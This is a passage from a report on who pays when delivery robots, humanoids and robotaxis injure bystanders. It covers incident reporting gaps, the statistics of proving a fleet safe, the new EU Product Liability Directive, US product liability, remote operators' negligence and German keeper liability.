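Gordon-Washington spent about half a day and made around ten phone calls trying to report the collision in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania does require companies to report incidents to the state transportation department, PennDOT, within 24 hours, and PennDOT can suspend a company that doesn't. Avride had filed its report. PennDOT told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the collision was the first officially reported case of its kind in the state.

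At the federal level, the CPSC referred the newspaper to NHTSA, which does not count sidewalk robots as motor vehicles and sent the newspaper back to state and local authorities. Avride told the newspaper that it had no public data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

The table compares the main reporting duties for injuries to the public. Police and traffic rules may add others.

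| Robot | Who receives the report | What triggers it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, US | NHTSA | A crash that meets the agency's criteria | Individual crash reports |
| Sidewalk robot, Pennsylvania | PennDOT | An incident, within 24 hours | PennDOT confirmed one case to a newspaper |
| Household humanoid, US | CPSC | A dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Recalls and consumers' complaints, but rarely the company's report |
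| Household humanoid, EU | National authority | An accident that causes death or serious harm to health | Alerts about dangerous products |
| Courier, US | No federal agency; a state or city if its rules require it | Depends on local rules | Depends on local rules |
| Courier, EU | Market surveillance authority | The manufacturer's belief that the robot breaks the rules and endangers people | An alert or recall, if one follows |

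In the EU row for the courier, a collision could go unreported if the manufacturer blames the pedestrian and so sees no breach of the Machinery Regulation. The incident-reporting rules due by 2028 would help only if the courier's AI counts as high-risk.

Figures reported under local rules are also hard to combine. NJDOT BPRC, a bicycle and pedestrian resource center in New Jersey, lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in the rules for delivery robots. One city may count only injuries, while another includes blocked ramps and broken glass. A common form could include the model version and operating hours, which Liu wants companies to report, and add the type of harm, whether a remote operator was in control, and the distance the fleet travelled that month.

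### What robotaxi data make possible

The data on robotaxis are much better. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, also publishes how far its cars drive.

According to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million km) through June.

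This is strong evidence, although Waymo did the analysis and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash count against the reports to NHTSA and redo the comparison with a different group of drivers. They can do neither for a sidewalk robot company that doesn't publish its injuries or its mileage.

A sidewalk robot company would also need to compare its robots with the couriers they replace. Couriers on bicycles and scooters hit pedestrians too, and a robot that replaces a car trip removes some risk from the road. A robot could therefore injure more pedestrians than a courier on foot and still be safer than a courier in a car. The fairest measure may be injuries per delivery, including injuries to people in other vehicles.

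### How far a fleet must travel without an injury

A company whose robots have injured nobody may still have too little experience to show that they are safe. Suppose injuries happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometer. The chance of no injuries over a distance d is:

P(no injuries) = e^(−rd)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the company needs a distance at which this chance would be only 5% if the rate were r. That happens when rd equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

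d = 3/r

To show that its robots injure fewer than one person per million kilometers, a company therefore needs them to travel 3 million km without injuring anyone. The courier robot covers about 50 km in a ten-hour day if it walks without a break. One robot would need more than 160 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 60 days.

| Injury rate to rule out | Distance with no injuries | Distance with one injury | Days for 1,000 couriers with no injuries |
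|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 474,000 km | 6 |
| 1 per million km | 3 million km | 4.7 million km | 60 |
| 1 per 10 million km | 30 million km | 47 million km | 600 |

At one injury per million kilometers, this fleet would have an injury every 20 days, or about 18 a year. A city might reasonably want a rate ten times lower. To demonstrate that rate, the fleet would have to walk for 600 days without an injury, and the manufacturer would probably update the software several times before the test was over.

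A safe fleet can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true injury rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of covering the required distance without an injury. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The probability that a safe enough fleet passes is the test's statistical power. A city could increase it by requiring a longer distance and allowing a few injuries. The third column shows the distance required if one injury is allowed.

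The calculation assumes that somebody records every injury. If the company learns of only half of them, it needs 6 million km without a reported injury to rule out a rate of one per million km. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay similar, so 3 million km on quiet campuses would not show that the same robots were safe outside a busy station.

After one of its robots broke the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, Serve Robotics said its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". If that means 300,000 deliveries, the rule of three puts the rate below one serious incident per 100,000 deliveries. At a rate just under that limit, a fleet making 8,000 deliveries a day would have a serious incident roughly every two weeks. Serve's statement doesn't define "serious".

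Near misses could provide evidence sooner than injuries because they should be much more common. If there were 100 near misses for every injury, a company's robots would need to travel only about a hundredth of the distance to measure the near-miss rate as precisely as the injury rate. The company would have to define a near miss, such as passing within 30 cm of a person at more than 1 m/s, and keep the same definition after software updates. It would also have to check that fewer near misses meant fewer injuries. A robot that gives walkers more room but reverses without detecting people behind it could have fewer near misses and still be dangerous.

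### What workplace injuries can add

Many US employers must keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid. They must also tell OSHA within eight hours if a worker dies and within 24 hours if one is hospitalized. Perez was at work when the robot hit her, so a spinal fracture would normally belong in her employer's log even though another company ran the robot. If the robot had hit a student on the way to class, the log would not have included the injury.

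Workplace records are useful for learning how robots hurt people. An unexpected restart or a fall after an emergency stop can happen on a sidewalk as well as in a warehouse, and a detailed accident report may identify the faulty part. Employers also know how many hours their staff work, so statisticians can calculate injury rates for whole industries.

Those rates do not apply to bystanders. Workers are adults, usually with training, and their hours at work do not measure time spent near a robot. A low rate may also be due more to fencing than to the robot's own safety. For example, the Agility humanoids that work inside a Plexiglas cage could have an excellent injury record because people rarely come within reach.

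The shop on the courier robot's route would be a better place to collect evidence, because staff and customers share the floor with the same robot. The retailer should already log injuries to staff. If it also recorded injuries to customers and the robot's hours in the shop, it could calculate an injury rate for each group. It would still need to estimate how many staff and customers the robot passed, and could do so roughly from the staff schedule and a door counter.

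## When the maker pays: defects in robots that learn and update

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause. It matters especially to bystanders, who have no contract with anyone involved. If the courier robot knocks down a child on the sidewalk, her parents could not realistically find out whether an engineer on another continent was careless.

Product liability in the EU is strict, so the child must prove a defect, her injury and the link between the two. She doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The defect requirement still limits claims, because a robot can hurt someone without being defective.

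The EU wrote its first product liability rules in 1985, when few products changed after they left the factory. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces them for products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in a data center, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Non-commercial free and open-source software is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a robot is liable for its defects.

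### Which robots come under the new rules

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, seven were at an early stage, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, the comment period on a draft ended on 12 November, but parliament had still not received a government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

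The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that is late in implementing the directive, the child would have to sue under the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Her family might also be able to claim against the state for the delay.

Robots that went on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, which are less favorable to injured people. Those rules lack the new presumptions about defects and leave it unclear whether software alone is a product. They also exclude the first €500 of property damage, a deduction that the new rules remove, as Januschewsky notes. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so new claims under the 1985 rules could arise until December 2036.

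The applicable rules depend on the date of the individual robot, not the model, so a contractor that buys its fleet in batches could have identical robots under different rules.

A substantial modification can bring an old robot under the new rules. According to the recitals of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), only such a modification makes a product essentially new, whether it comes from a mechanic, an update or the continuous learning of an AI system. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that "any substantial modification or update" may have this effect, which is probably too broad for ordinary updates. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition. The Machinery Regulation's definition excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, so most routine updates will leave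 an old robot under the old rules.

### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge expected safety by what the public at large may expect, not by what the buyer or the injured person expected. This test suits bystanders because they are part of the public, even though they never chose the robot.

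Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the robot's design, its foreseeable use, any recall and the relevant safety requirements. Several of the listed factors are particularly relevant to the courier:

- **Learning.** The court considers how any ability to keep learning affects safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. A manufacturer whose robot taught itself to cut corners can't defend itself by saying that nobody programmed this.
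- **Cybersecurity.** A robot that is too easy to hack can be defective. If an attacker steers it into a pedestrian through such a weakness, the manufacturer owes the full compensation even though the attacker acted deliberately.
- **Lost connections.** The manufacturer is not responsible for the internet service itself, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection fails could be defective.
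- **Presentation.** Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual about keeping children away would do little for the manufacturer.

The recitals also count children's predictable behavior as foreseeable use. They refer to children who use a product. The child on the sidewalk isn't using the courier, but the manufacturer can predict her behavior just as easily.

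A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The manufacturer of an older delivery robot need not match every improvement in the next model, and a new update does not by itself prove that the previous version was defective.

### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Article 11 keeps this defense except where the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or a missing safety update, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control.

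The manufacturer has control in this sense if it supplies an update, agrees to let another company supply one, or is simply able to send updates. If the courier's AI supplier sends new versions straight to the robots with the manufacturer's agreement, the manufacturer is liable for them too. If the contractor installed a navigation program from an unrelated company, the manufacturer would not be responsible merely because the robot accepted it.

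Control also affects which safety expectations a court applies to the robot. Normally the court applies those from the date the product went on the market, but for a robot that still receives updates, it applies those from the date the robot left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that sold the courier in 2027 and still updated it in 2031 would have to meet the expectations of 2031.

Giving up the ability to send updates would not help a manufacturer much in avoiding this liability, because other EU law requires updates even though the directive does not. According to a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, a manufacturer could be liable for harm caused by a lack of security updates, and the act itself should set the duty to provide them. Cutting off a robot that continues to learn would not help much either, since its ability to develop dangerous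 behavior was part of the original design.

The manufacturer can also raise the development risk defense, which could matter for robots. Under this defense, it is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, while it controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A manufacturer might argue that no test could have revealed that its detector would miss a particular child in a yellow raincoat. The better view is that the defect is the detector's unreliability, which engineers know about, and not the particular miss. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defense, while Germany keeps it for most products.

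The manufacturer is also not liable if the defect results from compliance with a legal requirement. Machinery law requires a remote-controlled robot to stop immediately when it loses its signal, so if a two-legged robot fell during such a stop, its manufacturer might raise this defence. The defence should fail if the manufacturer could have met the requirement with a stable, wheeled robot, because the law did not require the robot to have legs.

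### Getting the evidence

Most of the evidence about a robot belongs to the company that the injured person is suing. Under Article 9, once claimants have shown that their claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in a form that is easy to understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing.

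Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 gives them several presumptions. A court must presume a defect if:

1. the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that it should;
2. the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example because it lacks a data log that the law requires; or
3. an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances.

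If the product is defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

A further presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure. Claimants then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Union mentions machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

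The robot's safety data could be deleted before the family sues. The child has three years to sue from when her family knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving robot's safety data to be available for only one year. If the manufacturer has already deleted the data, failing to disclose it may not trigger the first presumption. A robot with frozen software may not have to record the data at all. It is also unsettled whether a court can order disclosure of records that the regulation reserves for authorities. Within days of the accident, the family's lawyer should ask all the companies to preserve their data.

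The contractor may hold the best record of what the remote operators saw, but if the family sues only the manufacturer, the directive does not require the contractor to disclose anything. The family must then rely on national rules about evidence from third parties.

National laws will differ here, although the directive aims for uniform rules. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to compile new documents, while Finland's covers only existing evidence and excludes fines for refusing. Reed Smith says Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier to obtain. The directive does not expressly permit this variation, so judges may have to decide whether it is lawful.

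### A collision after a faulty update

Suppose the AI supplier releases an update, with the manufacturer's consent, to stop the courier from braking for posters of people. The update also makes the person detector ignore small figures close to a wall. The next morning, the courier walks into a six-year-old girl standing outside a bakery, and she breaks her wrist.

Her claim should succeed. A robot that walks into a child standing in plain view has obviously malfunctioned, so the court should presume a defect. A broken wrist is typical of such a collision, so the court should also presume that the defect caused the injury. If the manufacturer disputes either point, her lawyer can ask for the test results for both software versions and for reports of similar collisions.

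The manufacturer cannot argue that the robot was safe when it was sold, because it agreed to the update. The development risk defense is also unlikely to succeed. The previous version detected children beside walls, so comparing the two versions would have revealed the problem.

The AI supplier is liable alongside the manufacturer, because its defective component made the robot defective. It could avoid liability only by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or the manufacturer's instructions, for example an order to ignore anything under 120 cm tall near a wall. The girl may claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

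The result should be the same even if the manufacturer had sent a correction at midnight and the contractor had not installed it by morning. A manufacturer is generally not liable for the lack of an update that the robot's owner neglected to install. But here the defect came from an update the manufacturer had approved, so the contractor's delay does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the girl.

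### A child who ran out

Now suppose the update never happened and the courier works as designed. It is walking at 1.4 m/s when the girl runs out of the bakery doorway, 1 m to the side of its path, at 3 m/s. She reaches the path in a third of a second. The courier detects her at once, but with the reaction time and braking used earlier it needs 0.7 seconds to stop, so it is still moving at about 1 m/s when they collide.

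This claim is uncertain. Nothing malfunctioned, so the presumption for obvious malfunctions doesn't apply. The presumption for complicated cases probably doesn't either, since the robot's speed and braking distance are easy to explain. The girl would have to prove that the design was unsafe.

Her best argument is that the courier should slow down near doorways. If it had been travelling at 0.5 m/s, it would have slowed to about 0.13 m/s by the time she reached it. The public could reasonably expect this precaution from a 60 kg machine, because children run out of shops. The manufacturer would reply that she was running at 3 m/s and would have hurt herself even on a stationary robot. It could add that a human courier moving at the same pace as the robot would not have stopped in time.

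It is unclear whether a court should compare the robot with a careful person or with the safest robot available. The human comparison is easy to understand, but it would excuse a robot from precautions it could easily take. A robot never gets impatient, and slowing to 0.5 m/s for 100 m of its route would add only about two minutes to a delivery. A court could reasonably expect this precaution, even though no harmonized standard yet sets a speed for passing doorways. A manufacturer that ignored such a standard would have a much weaker case.

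The girl's own behavior might reduce her compensation, since Article 13 lets courts consider an injured person's fault. Whether a six-year-old can be at fault depends on national law. In Germany, children under seven are not legally responsible for damage they cause, and courts apply the same age limit when they assess a child's share of the blame.

Her parents' inattention, by contrast, should not reduce what the manufacturer owes her if the robot was defective. Under the directive, the fault that counts is that of the injured person and of anyone "for whom the injured person is responsible". A child isn't responsible for her parents, so a father who was looking at his phone is a third party.

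If the court finds no defect, she receives nothing under the directive, however serious her injury. She would then have to claim against the contractor, either for carelessness or under a national rule that makes operators strictly liable.

### When the manufacturer is abroad

The courier's manufacturer is liable even though it is outside the EU, but a judgment against it may be hard to enforce. The directive therefore lets the girl sue other companies too.

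| Company | When it is liable for a defective courier |
|---|---|
| Importer | Whenever the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Authorized representative in the EU | Whenever the manufacturer is outside the EU and has appointed one in writing |
| Fulfillment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and ships robots it doesn't own | Only if the EU has no importer or authorized representative |
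| Distributor | Only if nobody can identify one of the liable companies in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the request |

Neither the retailer nor the contractor appears in the table, because neither sells the robot, but either could still become liable as a manufacturer. The contractor would become liable if it substantially modified the robot without the manufacturer's consent and put it back to work. The retailer might become liable if its branding on the robot suggested that it made the machine. An ordinary advertisement on the robot's side probably doesn't suggest that, but the retailer would be wise to show the real manufacturer's name as well.

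The directive may leave a gap if the contractor orders the robots directly from abroad for its own use. An importer is whoever places a foreign product on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time. The contractor doesn't supply the robots to anyone, so it could argue that the foreign manufacturer placed them on the market itself. If that argument succeeded and there was no authorized representative, fulfillment provider or distributor, the girl would have no one in the EU to sue under the directive. Member states may compensate people in her position through special schemes, but they don't have to.

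Even a liable importer may be a small company with little money, and the directive does not require it to carry insurance.

### Harm that the directive does not cover

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. A pedestrian can claim for an anxiety disorder she develops after a humanoid falls on her, but not for a fright alone.

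It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim under it, so if the courier breaks the bakery's window, the bakery has to rely on other law. A bicycle is covered if its owner uses it both for delivery work and for weekend rides. The girl's phone is also covered, as are any private photos on it that the collision destroys.

Under the EU's product liability directive, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If a delivery robot records a girl every morning on her way to school, her family may have a claim under data protection law, but not under the directive. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as a day's pay lost because a robot blocked a doorway.

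Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, so courts in two member states could award different sums for the same broken wrist, even after both states have adopted the directive.

### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, made by judges. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. It divides defects into three kinds:

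- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, such as a courier with a cracked knee joint. Liability for this is strict.
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it.
- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk. Warnings help a bystander only if they change what the operator does.

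Bystanders injured by a defective product can sue its maker. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim by people in another car after an allegedly defective vehicle crossed the road and hit them. The court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a reputable seller. Courts in other states have generally allowed such claims too.

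A mistake in an update that reaches every courier would usually count as a design defect, because each robot runs the software as its developer released it. The girl outside the bakery would then need to propose a reasonable alternative design, and the previous version is one. Federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later correction to prove a defect, so an older version that worked is especially useful. Under US procedure, her lawyers can also demand documents from both the contractor and the manufacturer.

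In the case of the girl who ran out, many courts would apply the risk-utility test, which weighs the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down near doorways adds two minutes to each delivery, which comes to 20 cents if the courier costs $6 an hour to run. Suppose also that one delivery in 100,000 ends in a doorway collision, that these collisions cause $30,000 of harm on average, and that slowing down would prevent half of them. The benefit is then 15 cents per delivery, less than the cost. If the average harm were $60,000, the benefit would be 30 cents and the faster design would fail the test.

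Juries rarely calculate this precisely, and they also consider factors such as how visible the danger is. But the result depends heavily on the collision rate, which robot companies seldom publish. Some states make this easier for claimants. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

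A 2025 verdict shows how a bystander's claim can work when a person shares control with software. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, ran through a junction and hit a parked car. The crash killed a woman standing beside it and badly injured her companion. A federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for $129 million in compensatory damages and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed about $243 million in total and said it would appeal. Under the EU directive, the driver's mistake would not have reduced Tesla's liability, so a European claimant could have sought all of the compensation from the company, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

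US courts still disagree about whether software is a product. This matters more for the AI supplier, which may only offer a model over the internet, than for the courier's manufacturer, which sells a physical machine with software inside. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial court, but the distinction is easier to apply to a robot, because a command to move a leg hardly expresses an idea.

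In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, allow product liability suits against their developers in federal court, and require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

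Foreign manufacturers can be harder to sue in the US than in the EU. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that a worker who had injured his hand on a British machine in New Jersey could not sue its manufacturer there, because the company had not directed its business at that state. A manufacturer that knowingly supplies a fleet to one city and keeps updating it has closer ties to the state, so the girl would have a stronger case for suing there than the worker did. She could also sue a US company that had sold the robot. Many states protect sellers who had no part in the defect, though often not when the manufacturer cannot be sued.

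### Whether strict liability deters useful robots

The German industry federation BDI argues that the new rules tilt a balanced system against manufacturers, create legal uncertainty and invite abusive lawsuits, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), the German parliament's register of lobbying. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly to protect innovation. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement from the German chambers of commerce, objects mainly to the disclosure rules. It argues that companies will have to keep elaborate records to protect themselves from claimants fishing for evidence. Business leaders at a Brussels roundtable also warned that inconsistent national laws would increase the risk of litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

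A better economic argument than these is that strict liability could keep a robot off the market even when the robot would make the streets safer overall. A delivery robot that replaces a van may prevent road injuries, but its manufacturer earns nothing for preventing them and still has to pay for the injuries the robot's defects cause.

The size of this effect depends on how often the robots injure people. If the courier injures one person per million kilometers and the average claim is €50,000, liability costs 5 cents per kilometer, or 10 cents for a 2 km round trip, which would hardly stop a useful service. At one injury per 100,000 km, it costs €1 per delivery, which might stop one. Strict liability therefore costs the most for the robots that injure people most often, which are the ones it should deter. Legal fees add to these costs, and a start-up may struggle to buy insurance before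 it has an injury record.

The European Union expects the new rules to encourage the use of new technology, because people will keep the same protection whatever hurts them and companies will know what they are liable for. The claim about companies is optimistic, since courts have yet to interpret so many of the terms. But the directive gives innovators some protection. It requires a defect, allows the development risk defense, and does not penalize a company just because a rival makes something better. It also lets a robot's manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software company, without changing the injured person's rights.

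The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), estimates that the new disclosure duties may cost businesses about €26,000 a year in total. That looks too low, since one dispute over a neural network could cost more. The chambers of commerce have a point about the work involved, but without disclosure the child's family would have to prove a software defect without seeing the software's records.

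The political dispute has moved to claims that require proof of carelessness. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in an October 2026 European Parliament debate, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act may prevent some accidents, but it doesn't give an injured person compensation. The girl whom the courier hit after the faulty update doesn't need to prove carelessness, so the withdrawal makes little difference to her. It matters more to the girl who ran out of the bakery, whose only claim may be against the contractor.

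## When the operator pays: supervision, remote control and insurance

If the courier robot had no defect, the girl who ran out of the bakery has to seek compensation from the contractor. In most countries she must prove that the contractor or its staff were careless, unless a strict liability rule applies. Many countries have such a rule for cars, but it often excludes slow machines.

### Owner, operator, remote operator and maker

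A single robot may have a separate maker, operator, remote operator and owner. The owner holds legal title and may be a leasing company that never handles the machine.

The courier's maker and operator are separate companies. The contractor might also employ the remote operators, and a leasing company might own the robot. Serve Robotics, by contrast, designs and operates its robots, although suppliers manufacture them.

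A company that fills several roles is easier to sue. If one of Serve's robots reversed into a pedestrian, Serve would probably be liable whether its software or its employee made the mistake. But after a collision with the courier, the contractor can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the remote operator. *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), an article by the UK law firm Hill Dickinson, recommends contracts that state clearly who is responsible. Such a contract can settle which company ultimately pays, but it does not bind the girl, because she never signed it.

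### How much remote operators do

Companies publish little about remote operation, and their figures are hard to compare. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a piece of investor research, relays Starship's claim that its robots run autonomously more than 99% of the time. Serve aims to have people steer for less than 5% of the miles. A robot that needs five minutes of help at a blocked curb adds a lot to the time people spend helping but almost nothing to the miles they steer.

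Even if people controlled the robots only 1% of the time, 3,000 robots each working ten hours a day would require 300 hours of human control a day.

How many robots each person supervises is also mostly unknown. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that Serve discloses neither this number nor how often its robots need help. Waymo is more open about its robotaxis. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Human Progress. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule.

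The number of robots one person can safely supervise depends on how often the robots need help. Suppose each robot needs help once an hour for two minutes. A person supervising 20 robots is then busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so about two in three requests arrive while another robot is getting help. With ten robots, about one in three do. Waiting may be harmless for a robot at the edge of a wide sidewalk, but not for one in the middle of a crosswalk.

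Delay limits what a remote operator can prevent. Coco's robots send live video over mobile networks to human pilots, who handle the complex maneuvers, according to R&D World. Sacra reports that Coco can hand control to a person in under 300 milliseconds. A courier robot moving at 1.4 m/s travels 42 cm in 300 milliseconds. If the person then takes 1.5 seconds to understand the scene and react, the robot travels a total of 2.5 m before it starts to brake. Remote operators can therefore guide a robot around scaffolding, but they react too late to make emergency stops.

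Coco and Serve both use remote operators, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, but supervision did not prevent the Chicago crashes that the article covers.

Remote operators may also be in another country. In an early trial in Hamburg, an operator in Estonia monitored the robots continuously while a handler walked beside them, according to BMWi, Germany's economics ministry. Either person could intervene immediately. This is a cautious way to begin, but it saves no labor because two people watch each robot.

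### When a remote operator looks away

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must generally show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

Suppose the courier robot stops at scaffolding and signals a remote operator for help. She approves a path along the curb, then turns to a message on another screen. Six seconds later, the robot walks into a man who has been standing in plain view. An attentive operator could have stopped the robot in about two seconds, so her carelessness was a cause of his injury. The robot itself should have detected him, so he may also have a claim against the manufacturer.

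A remote operator whose mistake injures someone will rarely pay the damages herself. In the United States, employers are liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. German law presumes that the employer chose or supervised the employee badly, but the employer can escape liability by proving that it took proper care. If the operator works for an outside call center, the company that hired the call center may not be liable for her mistake, although US law makes exceptions for some dangerous work.

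The man may have a better claim based on the contractor's own decisions. A person supervising 20 robots that each need help every hour will eventually miss something, however conscientious they are. His lawyer should ask for the shift plan, the training records and the log of unanswered requests. In a state such as Florida, which requires active control or monitoring of robots on the sidewalk, many courts would treat a breach of that duty as negligence or evidence of it.

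Negligence law can also discourage supervision. A company that assigns an employee to watch its robots can be liable if that employee is inattentive, but if it assigns nobody, the injured person must prove that a careful company would have assigned someone. A legal duty to monitor makes this much easier to prove, especially if it limits how many robots each person may monitor.

None of this helps the girl outside the bakery, who reached the robot's path too quickly for any remote operator to react. Her lawyer would have to criticize an earlier decision, such as sending the robot past a busy shop door at full speed. She has a reasonable case if the contractor knew of near misses at that door and could have set a lower speed, but without such evidence she may well lose.

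### Germany's keeper liability and slow vehicles

Under Germany's stricter rule for motor vehicles, the vehicle's keeper must pay for injuries and damage arising from its operation, even if no one was careless. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has the power to decide on its use. In the courier's case, that is the contractor, not the leasing company.

Only force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event, excuses the keeper from liability. Technical defects and errors in the vehicle's automation normally don't qualify as force majeure, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service. A child running out of a shop wouldn't qualify either. If the rule applied to the courier, the contractor would have to compensate the girl in full, because a six-year-old is too young to share the blame.

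German law also provides for a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate an autonomous vehicle from outside or approve its maneuvers. The supervisor is liable only if careless. An injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Compensation for personal injury under strict liability is limited to €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving function causes the harm.

The rule covers more than collisions with a moving vehicle. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), a government bill on electric scooters, explains that a parked vehicle can still be "in operation" if it obstructs traffic. This may include a scooter that someone has knocked over, but not a vehicle that someone deliberately sets on fire. By the same reasoning, a cyclist who hit a delivery robot that had stopped on a path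 after losing its connection could probably claim compensation.

The rule exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, which may defeat the girl's claim because the courier walks at about 5 km/h. The exemption does not apply to a vehicle with an autonomous driving function while it is driving autonomously, so her claim may depend on whether the courier is such a vehicle.

The statute, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, defines these as motor vehicles that can drive themselves in a defined operating area and have certain technical equipment. Among other things, they must be able to stop in a safe place and switch on their hazard lights, which a two-legged robot is unlikely to have. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit at this level of automation in April 2026.

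The Hamburg authorities classed the robots in the trial as motor vehicles, but that does not make them autonomous vehicles in this sense. Starship Technologies' *Entwurf eines Memos für eine Verordnung zum skalierten Betrieb von Lieferrobotern*, a lobbying paper, argues that they should count as autonomous vehicles, because the government could then admit them to sidewalks by regulation. The company acknowledges that no high court appears to have decided the question and that no source it reviewed shows that parliament had sidewalk robots in mind. It presents its plan as leaving the liability rules unchanged. The wording of the rules would stay the same, but the classification would probably make the keepers of Starship's robots strictly liable.

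For now, the 20 km/h exemption probably leaves most sidewalk robots outside strict liability. Even Starship's classification would leave two odd gaps in that liability. The exemption could apply again whenever a remote operator steered the robot, because it would no longer be driving autonomously. It could also apply again in a lobby, because the operating area has to be public road space.

Germany has decided to end the exemption for electric scooters. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of the quarter after publication. It does not cover delivery robots, because the scooter category is for small vehicles that people ride. Other slow vehicles stay exempt, partly because they are rare in traffic.

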